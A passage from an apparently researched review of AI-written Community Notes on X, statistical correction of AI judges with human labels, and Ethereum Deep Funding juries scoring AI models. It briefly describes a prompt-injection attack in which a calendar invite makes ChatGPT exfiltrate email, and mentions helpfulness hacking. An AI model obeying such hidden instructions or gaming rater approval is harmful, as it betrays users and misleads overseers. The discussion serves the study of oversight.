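| Li and Bakker | Same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Purnell | All posts | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of posts. AI writers get their posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests and other signs of doubt, while people can write about anything. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes in general. So an AI writer can look twice as good as people just by working on posts where notes tend to succeed.

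People can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do, but this difference matters little. About 18% of human notes in Purnell's data are of this kind, and leaving them out would raise the human success rate to 10.8% at most.

When AI and human writers add notes to the same post, the AI notes are at a disadvantage because they usually come later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and 66% of the human notes on these shared posts came before the AI notes. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, and the formula marks down notes with few ratings.

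When Li and Bakker allowed for this, most of the gap closed. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached helpful status. For notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The first comparison is limited because the number of ratings may partly depend on how good a note is, and the second covers only 405 notes.

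Individual raters liked the AI notes somewhat better. On average, 90% of politically neutral raters found an AI note helpful, compared with 77% for a human note. The gap was smaller among right-leaning raters, at 73% and 67%. These figures include people who rated only one of the notes on a post. People who rated both usually gave them the same rating, and when they didn't, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time. Yet when Li and Bakker compared the final scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time, with a confidence interval from 43% to 50%.

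Li and Bakker's AI writer seems to have been about as good overall as the people who wrote on the same posts, and less likely to write a note that raters rejected. Purnell found a much larger advantage for AI. The choice of posts probably explains a lot of that difference, although some of the other AI writers may have been better than theirs.

Success rates also depend on whether researchers count deleted notes, since leaving them out makes an AI writer that deletes its failed notes look more successful. DiResta counts them and finds that about 9% of notes by X's own AI writers are rated helpful, a lower rate than that of some prolific human writers.

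Purnell tries to separate quality from the shortage of raters by looking only at notes that reached a verdict. Of these, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. He estimates that 7,040 AI notes still short of ratings would yield 6,193 more helpful notes if they got enough ratings. This assumes that they are as good as the notes that reached a verdict. Miller and colleagues note that volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so the notes short of ratings are probably worse.

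The raters' tags suggest what AI does well. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful praised its sources more often if AI had written it (58% against 51%). Those who had criticisms were less likely to call an AI note biased or argumentative, but more likely to say it wasn't needed (37% against 26%). Purnell describes a note that correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

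Critical raters called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24% of the time versus 23%). AI notes drew fewer critical ratings, so they also drew fewer "incorrect" labels in total. Still, the AI's advantage seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from accuracy.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which AI and people write together. When a volunteer with a good record as a writer flags a post, X's AI model Grok drafts a note. Other volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. A language model selects which suggestions to accept, Grok writes a new version, and people rate it again. This can continue until the note settles or two weeks pass without a change.

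*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of AI-written notes that X had produced by early May, on 10,600 posts. Feedback helped, as both the final version and the best version scored higher on average than the first draft. Notes with more revisions improved more, while suggestions from very partisan raters brought smaller gains.

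Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. One post can have several versions of a collaborative note, so the share of posts that got a helpful one could be higher, but no higher than about 3.3%.

The main problem was again a lack of ratings. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, so each revision needed approval from a largely new group. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next. The participants were mostly experienced contributors with strong political leanings, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes.

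About 40% of people's suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all. Nearly 5% objected to the use of AI. The model accepted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. The model decides the final text, although people can still vote the note down.

The low success rate may also be due to the kind of posts that get collaborative notes. More than three-quarters of these posts had no other note, perhaps because other writers had avoided them as difficult or obscure.

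### Who writes the notes now

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day in autumn 2025. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

At the time, Indicator believed that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. Purnell called the operators unknown in June and warned that a few of them could give the notes a consistent slant. In October, after X's engineers had published their paper and code, DiResta and her co-authors at Indicator reported that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. In September, six accounts using the Community Writer wrote 55% of all helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers submitted.

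Miller and colleagues stress that X's program has to follow the same quotas as everyone else's and gets its posts through the same public channel. DiResta replies that it still has large advantages. X's own posts are among the sources that notes cite most, and X can search them for free, while outsiders have to pay for access. X can also afford to draft notes in bulk. Its six accounts drafted about 240,000 in June, and about 3,600 of those were rated helpful.

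Although the total number of notes shown rose by 86%, these figures suggest that the number written by people fell by roughly 16% or more. If AI wrote at least 55% of the notes shown in September 2026, people wrote at most 45% of a total that was 1.86 times as large as a year earlier. That is about 84% of the earlier total, nearly all of which people had written. AI may have caused some of the fall by getting to posts first, but the number of people writing notes was already going down before AI writers arrived.

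### Are people still in charge?

Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and cited the growing number of such notes as evidence. The number also grows when AI writes more, although human raters had to approve every one of these notes. X decides which posts AI writers see, how many notes they may submit and what score a note needs. Raters can reject any note, but they can approve only what someone has proposed. The value of their approval depends on whether there are enough of them, whether they act quickly enough, whether an organised group can outvote them, and whether they can tell a true note from a false one.

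**Volunteers.** A 2025 Indicator analysis found that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, and that the number had mostly fallen since. Among those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months. Among those who started a year later, 54% did. The analysis also compared newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note scored just below it. Having the note published made people about 5% more likely to write again, so a system that publishes few human notes will slowly lose some of its writers.

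These figures cover writers, but the scheme now depends more on raters. The share of notes waiting for ratings has hardly changed, so the feared surge in AI notes doesn't seem to have overwhelmed raters so far. One reason may be that AI notes need fewer ratings. Purnell counts 304 ratings for each AI note that became public and 908 for each human one, though the choice of posts probably explains part of the difference.

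**Speed.** Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a note. But Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its public note at 26 hours, and cites studies in which about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time the note appeared. A few very slow notes raise that average. Purnell found that notes that received a verdict did so a median of about six hours after being written, whether by a person or an AI.

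AI can get a note proposed sooner. On posts where both X's program and another writer proposed notes, the program was first 60% of the time. But AI can't do much to shorten the hours that raters need to evaluate a note.

Laprevotte proposes to shorten the delays by changing the rule for publication. X would publish a note as soon as its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several previously published notes. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X had not, and raters judged them about as favourably as the notes that only X's system had published. But the rule missed about a quarter of the notes that X did publish. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, so a different rule alone won't make notes fast.

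**Coordinated rating.** A group can suppress a note by having its members rate it as unhelpful. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could block every note they targeted once they made up about 20% of all raters, while other notes were unaffected. A group that targeted only a few posts could presumably make up 20% of those posts' raters with far fewer accounts. Getting a bad note published is harder because it needs support from both sides, but Laprevotte cites research in which strategically placed accounts faked such agreement.

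Simulations can't show how often this happens on X, which limits the influence of single accounts and looks for groups that act together. But people do try it, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

**Accuracy.** The best evidence that approved notes are true is a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and the subject had plenty of authoritative sources.

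Raters have also stopped some bad AI notes. CJR found one that said an event in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, and volunteers kept it from appearing. But a note can do harm even if raters don't approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that a news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was new, and the note was never approved. But someone took a screenshot of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz used the screenshot in a post that he later deleted.

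True notes often fail, especially on partisan subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The rumour began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website updating its totals. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it. Both people and AI wrote notes, but none got enough support from both sides. AI notes may do a little better in such cases. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones, although the choice of posts affects this comparison too.

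So approval from both sides is fairly good evidence that a human-written note is accurate, at least on a subject like vaccines, but we can infer very little about whether a note is true from a lack of approval. It is less certain that approval is good evidence for AI notes, because X now trains a model on what raters have liked, which is how Li and colleagues expected helpfulness hacking to arise. Li and Bakker, Purnell, De and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues all measured what raters thought of AI notes, but none of them had experts check whether the approved notes were true. Having experts check a few hundred randomly chosen approved AI notes would be enough to show whether helpfulness hacking has become a serious problem.

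## Correcting AI labels with a small sample of human labels

A few hundred human labels can also correct thousands of labels from an AI judge. The judge labels every output, and people label a random sample of them. The average difference between the two sets of labels on that sample is roughly the judge's average error across all the outputs.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, turned this idea into a general method. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, f for the AI label and Y for the human label. The estimated pass rate is then

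(average of f over all items) + (average of Y − f over the checked items)

The first term is precise because it covers many items, but it will be wrong if the judge is too lenient or too strict. The second term estimates that error and removes it, and nobody needs to know how the judge works. The result is right on average even if the judge is bad, although a bad judge makes it less precise.

### A worked example

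Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers from a chatbot, and people check 200 of them at random:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 166 | 16 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 16 |

The judge passed 91% of these 200 answers and people passed 84%, so the judge seems to be 7 points too lenient. The corrected pass rate is 90 − 7 = 83%.

The precision of this figure depends on how much Y − f varies. Y − f is −1 for 16 answers, +1 for two and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 18/200 − 0.07², or 0.085. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The sampling error in the judge's own 90% adds almost nothing. With the human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200), or 2.6 points. Reducing it to 2.1 points would take about 310 human labels, so the AI labels are worth about 110 extra human ones.

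The 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 87% with the correction, and from 79% to 89% with human labels alone. Relying entirely on the judge would give 90%, plus or minus 0.6 points, but that narrow range is almost certainly wrong.

The same sum can be written as 84 + (90 − 91). People passed 84% of the sample. The AI judge passed 91% of the sample and 90% of the whole batch, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. Subtracting one point from the human pass rate uses the AI labels to correct for this chance difference between the sample and the batch.

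### How much a judge helps

A judge that passed 84% of answers at random would make things worse. Its labels would have nothing to do with quality, and the correction would raise the standard error from 2.6 points to 3.7. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prevent this with a tuning parameter, λ:

(average of Y over the checked items) + λ × (average of f over all items − average of f over the checked items)

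Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. It is 0 for the random judge and about 0.8 in the worked example, where it makes the 200 labels worth about 325 labels, up from about 310. With the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. But people have to estimate λ from the same few labels, so this is guaranteed only for large samples.

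According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), when there are far more AI labels than human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. In the example the squared correlation is 0.39, so the judge saves about 39% of the human labels. More AI labels can't raise that figure. If the judge labelled ten million answers instead of ten thousand, the standard error would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

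The savings therefore vary a lot from task to task. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many human or laboratory labels they needed to reach a conclusion at the 95% level:

| Conclusion | Labels needed with AI predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The median expression level of a yeast gene is above a set value | 764 | 900 |

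In all of their tests, treating the AI predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that comparing two AI systems requires a different correlation, the one between the judge's score *differences* and the human score differences between the two systems. A judge may separate good translations from bad ones very well and still be little help in choosing between two good translation systems. Gao and colleagues propose ranking automatic judges by the share of human labels each one saves. On this measure, even a judge that tends to prefer the worse output is useful, because λ can be negative.

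### Estimating the judge's error rates

The judge in the example agrees with people on 91% of answers but misses half of the bad ones. It passed 16 of the 32 answers that people failed. It also wrongly failed 2 of the 168 good answers, or 1.2%.

These two error rates give another way to correct the judge, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

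Here that is (10 − 1.2) / (50 − 1.2), or 18%, so the pass rate is 82%. But the standard error is about 3.6 points, larger than if we ignored the judge and used only the human labels. The formula divides by 0.49, which doubles any error in the numerator, and the catch rate comes from only 32 bad answers. The formula also uses the human labels only to estimate how accurate the judge is, although they also show directly how many answers are bad. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes the same instability in an experiment where the divisor was about 0.44. Calibrating the judge's numerical scores against human labels needed far less data.

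A judge's error rates are still useful for finding out what is wrong with it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses them to test whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 20%. If exactly 20% of the chatbot's answers were bad, this judge would mark about 11% of all its answers as bad. It actually marked 10%, so the best estimate of the chatbot's failure rate is below the limit. But the judge's error rates are themselves uncertain, and after allowing for that, the test would certify the chatbot only if the judge had marked fewer than 7.8% as bad, so the chatbot doesn't qualify.

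In experiments by Feng, Shen and colleagues, this test did much worse than it would have if the error rates had been known exactly. It was also less likely than prediction-powered methods to certify a safe system. They accept the weaker performance because their method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Choosing which items people check

If the AI judge is nearly always right about some answers and often wrong about others, people checking a random sample will spend most of their effort on answers where they agree with the judge. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès instead make a human check more likely for answers where the judge is less certain. They then divide each human correction by that answer's chance of being checked, so that answers more likely to be checked don't count too much.

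Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers and disagrees with people on 4% of them, but is unsure about the other 2,000 and disagrees on 29%. Its overall disagreement rate is still 9%. A random sample of 200 would include about 160 confident verdicts and 40 unsure ones. For the most precise estimate, the chance of checking an answer should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error in that group, which is the square root of the disagreement rate. People should therefore check about 120 confident verdicts and 80 unsure ones. Each correction then counts for 67 answers in the confident group and 25 in the unsure group. These 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 250 random ones would.

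Every item needs some chance of being checked by a person. If people checked only the judge's low-confidence answers, they would never see its high-confidence errors, of which there are about 320 here, and no weighting could make up for that.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several AI judges with different prices. For each item, the system selects which judges to use and sets the probability of a human check, all within one budget. In one test, a small and a large language model checked whether AI-written hospital summaries matched the patients' laboratory records. Combining the judges could give narrower intervals than using only one, but the gain depended on the prices, the budget and the kinds of errors the judges made.

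People often watch the results come in and stop when the interval looks narrow enough. This makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid, because people are more likely to stop when chance has made the data look clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines selective checking with intervals that stay valid whenever people stop. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, this method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, and the best rival method needed about 1,100. But an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 random human labels, and no AI, if people fix the number in advance and look only once. Being free to stop at any time therefore takes many more labels, and an organisation that can commit to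 a sample size may not need that freedom.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, instead use the AI's uncertainty to produce a whole set of good labels. An organisation might want 95% confidence that at most 5% of its 10,000 labels are wrong. Experts first label a small random sample, which shows how many errors the AI makes at each level of uncertainty. The method then sets an uncertainty cutoff, keeps the AI's labels below it and sends everything above it to the experts. If the AI's uncertainty estimates are poor, the experts have to label more items, but the 5% limit still holds. The limit applies only to the set as a whole, so the remaining errors could all be about one topic.

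### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want to use fewer human labels when they test a new model, and this is where an uncorrected AI judge can do the most damage. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores only 85.

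Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal happens whenever every model is right on all the questions the judge gets right, and on some others too. They also show that a judge can agree closely with people and still rank models in the wrong order, because the best models often differ by only a few points. Without further assumptions, a judge would have to agree with the true marks more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order.

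Correction fixes the order, given enough human labels, but Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't save very many of them. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Both the true marks and the judge's marks are pass or fail.
- People label a uniformly random sample of the items.
- The estimate is unbiased, and the method uses only the marks and not the content of the items.
- The judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model is (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ the model's true score).

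The squared correlation between the two sets of marks is then at most one half, so correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels there are.

For example, suppose a new model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge misgrades 50 of the answers. The judge then agrees with the true marks 95% of the time, but it makes as many errors as there are bad answers. In the best case, it catches all 50 bad answers and also fails 50 good ones, so half of its objections are wrong. Each human label is then as useful as 1.9 labels would be without the judge. If the judge misses 25 bad answers and fails 25 good ones, each label is only as useful as 1.3. If it misses all 50 bad answers, it passes everything and doesn't help.

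The newest models are likely to meet the last condition because they are often better than any model available to judge them. The accuracy a judge needs to escape the limit also rises as models improve. The judge must be wrong less than 5% of the time for this model, and less than 1% of the time for a model that is right 99% of the time. Slightly exceeding the required accuracy doesn't help much either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model could at best cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

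Real savings are usually smaller than these ceilings. In tests on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Gains were larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but they stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use.

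The galaxy result, with 189 labels instead of 449, doesn't contradict the theorem, because the study wasn't testing a model. The software only had to recognise spiral arms, and nothing but its training limited how accurately it could do that.

### Ways around the limit

The most promising way to avoid the limit is to choose tasks that are easier to judge than to do. A judge that can run a program's tests may be right far more often than the model that wrote the program. Dorner and colleagues also suggest training specialised judges where there is plenty of data, but neither approach helps much with an open-ended report.

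Another option is to accept some bias in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and keeps the estimates within it. If a true error rate lies outside its range, the result will be slightly off, but it will vary less from sample to sample. This reduced the mean squared error, which reflects both bias and variance, by up to about 9%. A version that handled the judge's confident and unsure verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly as much as 40% more human labels would. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

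Evaluators can also borrow labels from related tasks. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied whether chatbots' answers about the 2024 US presidential election varied with the user description they were given. They treated each combination of chatbot and user description as a separate task, with few human labels for each. For each task, they used labels from the other tasks to learn how the AI judge's scores relate to human scores, then corrected the result with the task's own labels. When labels were scarce, this made the intervals substantially narrower.

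They also prove that this method beats a well-tuned λ only if the relationship between the two sets of scores is curved, for instance if people see no difference between AI scores of 10 and 40 but a large one between 80 and 90. The method can't improve on λ when the judge only passes or fails outputs, because there are then only two possible scores, and two points always lie on a straight line. It also doesn't remove the limit for a weak judge, because Dorner and colleagues extend that limit to numerical scores, including recalibrated ones.

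The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the content of the items. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that it can be better to use AI labels for only some kinds of items and ignore the rest. But this year's improvements over the best earlier methods are generally closer to 20% or 30% than to a factor of ten. They reduce the number of human labels needed, but an evaluator who needed thousands to compare two leading models will probably still need thousands, or at least many hundreds.

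### What the method assumes

The correction is valid only if people check a random sample, or one drawn with a known chance of selecting each item. If the 200 answers were ones that users had complained about, the chatbot would look much worse than it is. The sample also has to resemble the outputs being corrected. A correction from March may be wrong in September if users have started to ask different questions, and a correction for one chatbot may not fit another.

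Statisticians can handle some changes of this kind. Angelopoulos and colleagues used labelled images of seawater from 2013 to correct a count of plankton in 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the particles. Their adjustment assumed that only the proportions had changed and that plankton looked the same as before. They left more complicated changes as an open problem.

The method also treats human labels as correct. Emmenegger and colleagues call human labels ground truth "not because they are noiseless" but because they define what the study is meant to measure. If people miss 30% of the bad answers in the worked example and never reject a good one, the true failure rate is about 24% instead of 17%. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, and more labels would only narrow it around the wrong figure. The correction will also be too small if people see the AI's verdict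 before giving their own.

Finally, the method estimates an average or a similar summary, such as a median, and doesn't show whether any single output is good. In the example, people failed 16 of the 182 answers that the judge had passed. At that rate, about 790 of the 9,000 answers it passed in the full batch are bad, and the correction doesn't identify which ones. The average can also hide a group of users for whom the chatbot does badly. If 5% of the questions are in Welsh, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, which is far too few to show whether the Welsh answers are good.

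## Human juries that score competing AI models

A small set of human labels can correct an AI judge's average and help people choose between competing AI models. The chosen model then makes thousands of decisions that no person has looked at.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed using human juries to score competing AI models in a February 2025 essay, under the slogan "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". People make a small number of careful judgments. Anyone may enter an AI model that makes all the decisions, and a fixed public rule rewards the models that best fit what the people decided. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments and can grade only 100. AI models grade all of them, and she uses the models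 whose grades come closest to her own 100.

Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* traces the idea to an essay Buterin wrote in November 2024. In Buterin's version, traders bet on what a slow, expensive human process would decide, and the organisers run the process only occasionally, to settle the bets.

Buterin opposes giving such decisions to a single AI. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* describes an attack in which a calendar invitation with hidden instructions makes ChatGPT search the victim's email and send the data to the attacker. If one AI divided up grant money, an applicant could try the same trick in a project description. In an open contest, a model that followed the hidden instructions would overpay that project and could lose to models that didn't. This protection works only if the human jury checks that project,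 so Buterin wants anyone to be able to trigger a spot check. The protection is also weaker if most entries rely on the same language model.

### From comparisons to money

Deep Funding, the main trial of the idea, divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that this takes three kinds of numbers: each project's share of the credit for Ethereum, the part of that credit due to the project's own work, and the division of the rest among the other software it uses. The organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives an example with a $350,000 pool. A project with a 10% share receives $35,000. If its own work accounts for 80% of its value, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to the software it uses.

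Jurors see two projects at a time and say which has been more valuable to Ethereum, and by what factor. Suppose a juror says that A is worth four times as much as B, and a model gives A 0.3 of the money and B 0.1, a ratio of three. The trial contest scored the model on the squared difference between the logarithms:

(ln 4 − ln 3)² = (1.39 − 1.10)² = 0.08

The model with the lowest average error wins. The error is calculated with logarithms, so if a juror gives a ratio of four, a model that gives eight is as wrong as one that gives two.

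Squaring gives extreme answers a lot of influence. Niemerg (2026), in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, mentions a juror who rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. A model that put the ratio at four would get an error of about 30 on that comparison, nearly 370 times the error above. After the software reconciled this answer with the others, Solidity received about a quarter of the money. The juror had no way to foresee this.

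The organisers also ran a prediction market using Huber loss, a formula that counts large errors less heavily. Even so, according to David Gasquez's notes on the project, *Deep Funding*, one collection of proposed Ethereum standards ended up with 30%, which jurors did not find reasonable. Whoever chooses the formula is also acting as a judge, because the choice strongly affects which projects and model builders get paid.

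### How consistent the jurors were

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Some compared Ethereum's main projects, which are of fairly similar standing. Others compared the software those projects use, which ranges from critical libraries to minor utilities. When exactly two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same winner 63% of the time for the main projects and 89% of the time for the more varied software.

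Two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the 63% agreement rate comes from only 60 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Disagreement among jurors also limits how well any model can predict an individual juror's choices. If two jurors agree 63% of the time, then on average no more than about 75% of jurors can be on the majority side of a pair. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would still differ from an individual juror at least a quarter of the time.

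The organisers had disagreed about whether jurors should spend a few seconds or several minutes on each pair. The median time per pair was 2.8 minutes for the main projects and 1.3 minutes for the other software. Jurors who took longer over the main projects did not reach noticeably different verdicts. For the other software, they tended to give smaller multiples but rarely chose a different winner. The times are rough because they include typing and breaks. Since nobody knows the right answers, the data can't show whether longer thought improves a verdict.

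In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez analysed 407 of the comparisons, which covered 321 different pairings. Most of those pairings (78.5%) had a judgment from only one juror. Leaving out one juror's 17 comparisons changed the projects' scores by an average of 34%, compared with 5% for the next most influential juror.

Gasquez found no juror who contradicted their own ranking, but the multiples jurors gave were often inconsistent. For example, a juror might rate A three times as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C instead of six times.

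Niemerg thinks jurors also exaggerate. Their median multiple was 5, but the median ratio between projects was only 1.8 in the set of weights that best fitted all the comparisons. Disagreement could explain much of that gap, though. Niemerg reports that jurors disagreed about the winner 40% of the time, as they would if 72% favoured A and 28% favoured B. If they all gave a multiple of 5, their answers would largely cancel out, and averaging them on a logarithmic scale would give a ratio of about 2. Teaching jurors to give smaller numbers would then make the combined ratios too small.

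### Few jurors in the 2026 round

The next round divides $350,000 among 98 projects, and a prediction market sets how much each receives. Traders buy a project's shares if they think the jury would value it more highly than the market does, and the jury's verdicts later determine who profits. Yeung and colleagues argue that this lets people bet only on projects they know about, and removes the incentive to enter many models in the hope that one will win. Gitcoin, the funding platform behind the round, lets evaluators' judgments override the market if someone seems to be manipulating it. Model builders can still compete for prizes in a separate contest.

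Niemerg built a new app, Verdict, that let anyone with an Ethereum name act as a juror. Buterin reposted the announcement, but after about three months only some 50 people had logged in and about 20 had finished. Most of the data came from people an organiser had contacted personally. Organisers collected nearly all the judgments about the software that projects use by sitting with a project's maintainer or talking them through the process on a call.

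Jurors received no pay, and a committee of three could reject judgments that lacked a strong rationale. Niemerg concludes that motivation was a bigger problem than the app, and suggests making a project eligible for money only if someone associated with it completes the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also have money at stake. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* lists this kind of bias among the open questions. The organisers could bar people from judging their own projects, but would then lose much of the knowledge Niemerg wants to bring in.

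### AI suggestions in the jury app

Verdict shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and, for each pair, an AI model's choice, multiple and reasons. Jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature. Maintainers see a table of the software that a project uses, with AI-suggested weights already filled in. They correct perhaps four to seven items instead of comparing as many as 70 from scratch.

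Few people know all 98 projects, so jurors probably need help. But the suggested choices and summaries also bring AI judgments into the verdicts that will be used to score AI models. Niemerg based the suggested choices on weights from Gasquez, a contestant who appears to have derived them from comparisons by language models. The model that made the suggestions was instructed to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. The model that wrote the summaries also received each project's rank and examples of how strong the language should be at different ranks, so even jurors who ignore a suggestion have read a description that fits it.

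Contestants used the pre-filled table to predict the jury's weights. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would change only a few values, and so based predictions mainly on the AI's weights. Another entrant in the same thread found that an item's rank in the AI's list accounted for 60% of what their model had learned.

Still, the maintainers don't seem to have simply approved what they saw. Across the three projects with public results, Anas measured a total gap of 1.037 between the AI's weights and the jury's. Each percentage point moved from one item to another counts twice in this gap, so the jury moved about 17% of each project's money on average. The other 83% is harder to interpret. The AI may have been right about it, or maintainers may have left numbers alone because they looked plausible, as raters often do when they see an AI's label first. A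 comparison with maintainers who started from an empty table would help to distinguish these explanations, but Niemerg doesn't report one.

### Does fitting a few judgments generalise?

The plan works only if a model that fits the jury's few comparisons also predicts what jurors would have decided about everything else. But very different models can fit the same comparisons perfectly. Suppose the jury has compared only A and B, and rated A four times as valuable as B. A model that gives A, B and C 40%, 10% and 50% of the money has no error, and neither does one that gives them 8%, 2% and 90%, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

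In the 2026 contest, the organisers released comparisons covering 59 of the 98 projects, and an entrant called Ash submitted three models with different assumptions about the other 39. In the part of the contest about the software that projects use, the public results covered just three of 83 projects. An entrant called bobs copied those results into three models, so all three had a perfect public score of 0.0000. Across the other 80 projects, even the two most similar models allocated 46% of the money differently, and the least similar pair allocated 60% differently.

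Some entrants tested whether lessons from one project carry over to another, by training a model on two of the three public projects and predicting the third. Their write-ups use different measures, but all of them can be converted into the approximate share of a project's money that a model put in the wrong place, according to the jury:

| Model | Test | Money misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's pre-filled weights, unchanged | No training | 17% |
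| Ash's model with 22 features | Train on two projects, predict the third | 19% |
| An entrant's decision trees, starting from the AI's weights | Train on two projects, predict the third | 32% |
| bobs's decision trees | Train on two projects, predict the third | 67% |
| James's formula, starting from the AI's weights | Submit to the leaderboard while the answers were hidden | 8% |

The three models that learned from the jury's verdicts on other projects did no better than the AI's original weights. An entrant called James did much better with a formula that also favoured widely used software and projects that jurors valued highly in the main comparisons. This is some evidence that jurors' views carry over, but three projects are too few to settle the question, and entrants could improve their models by watching how the public score changed.

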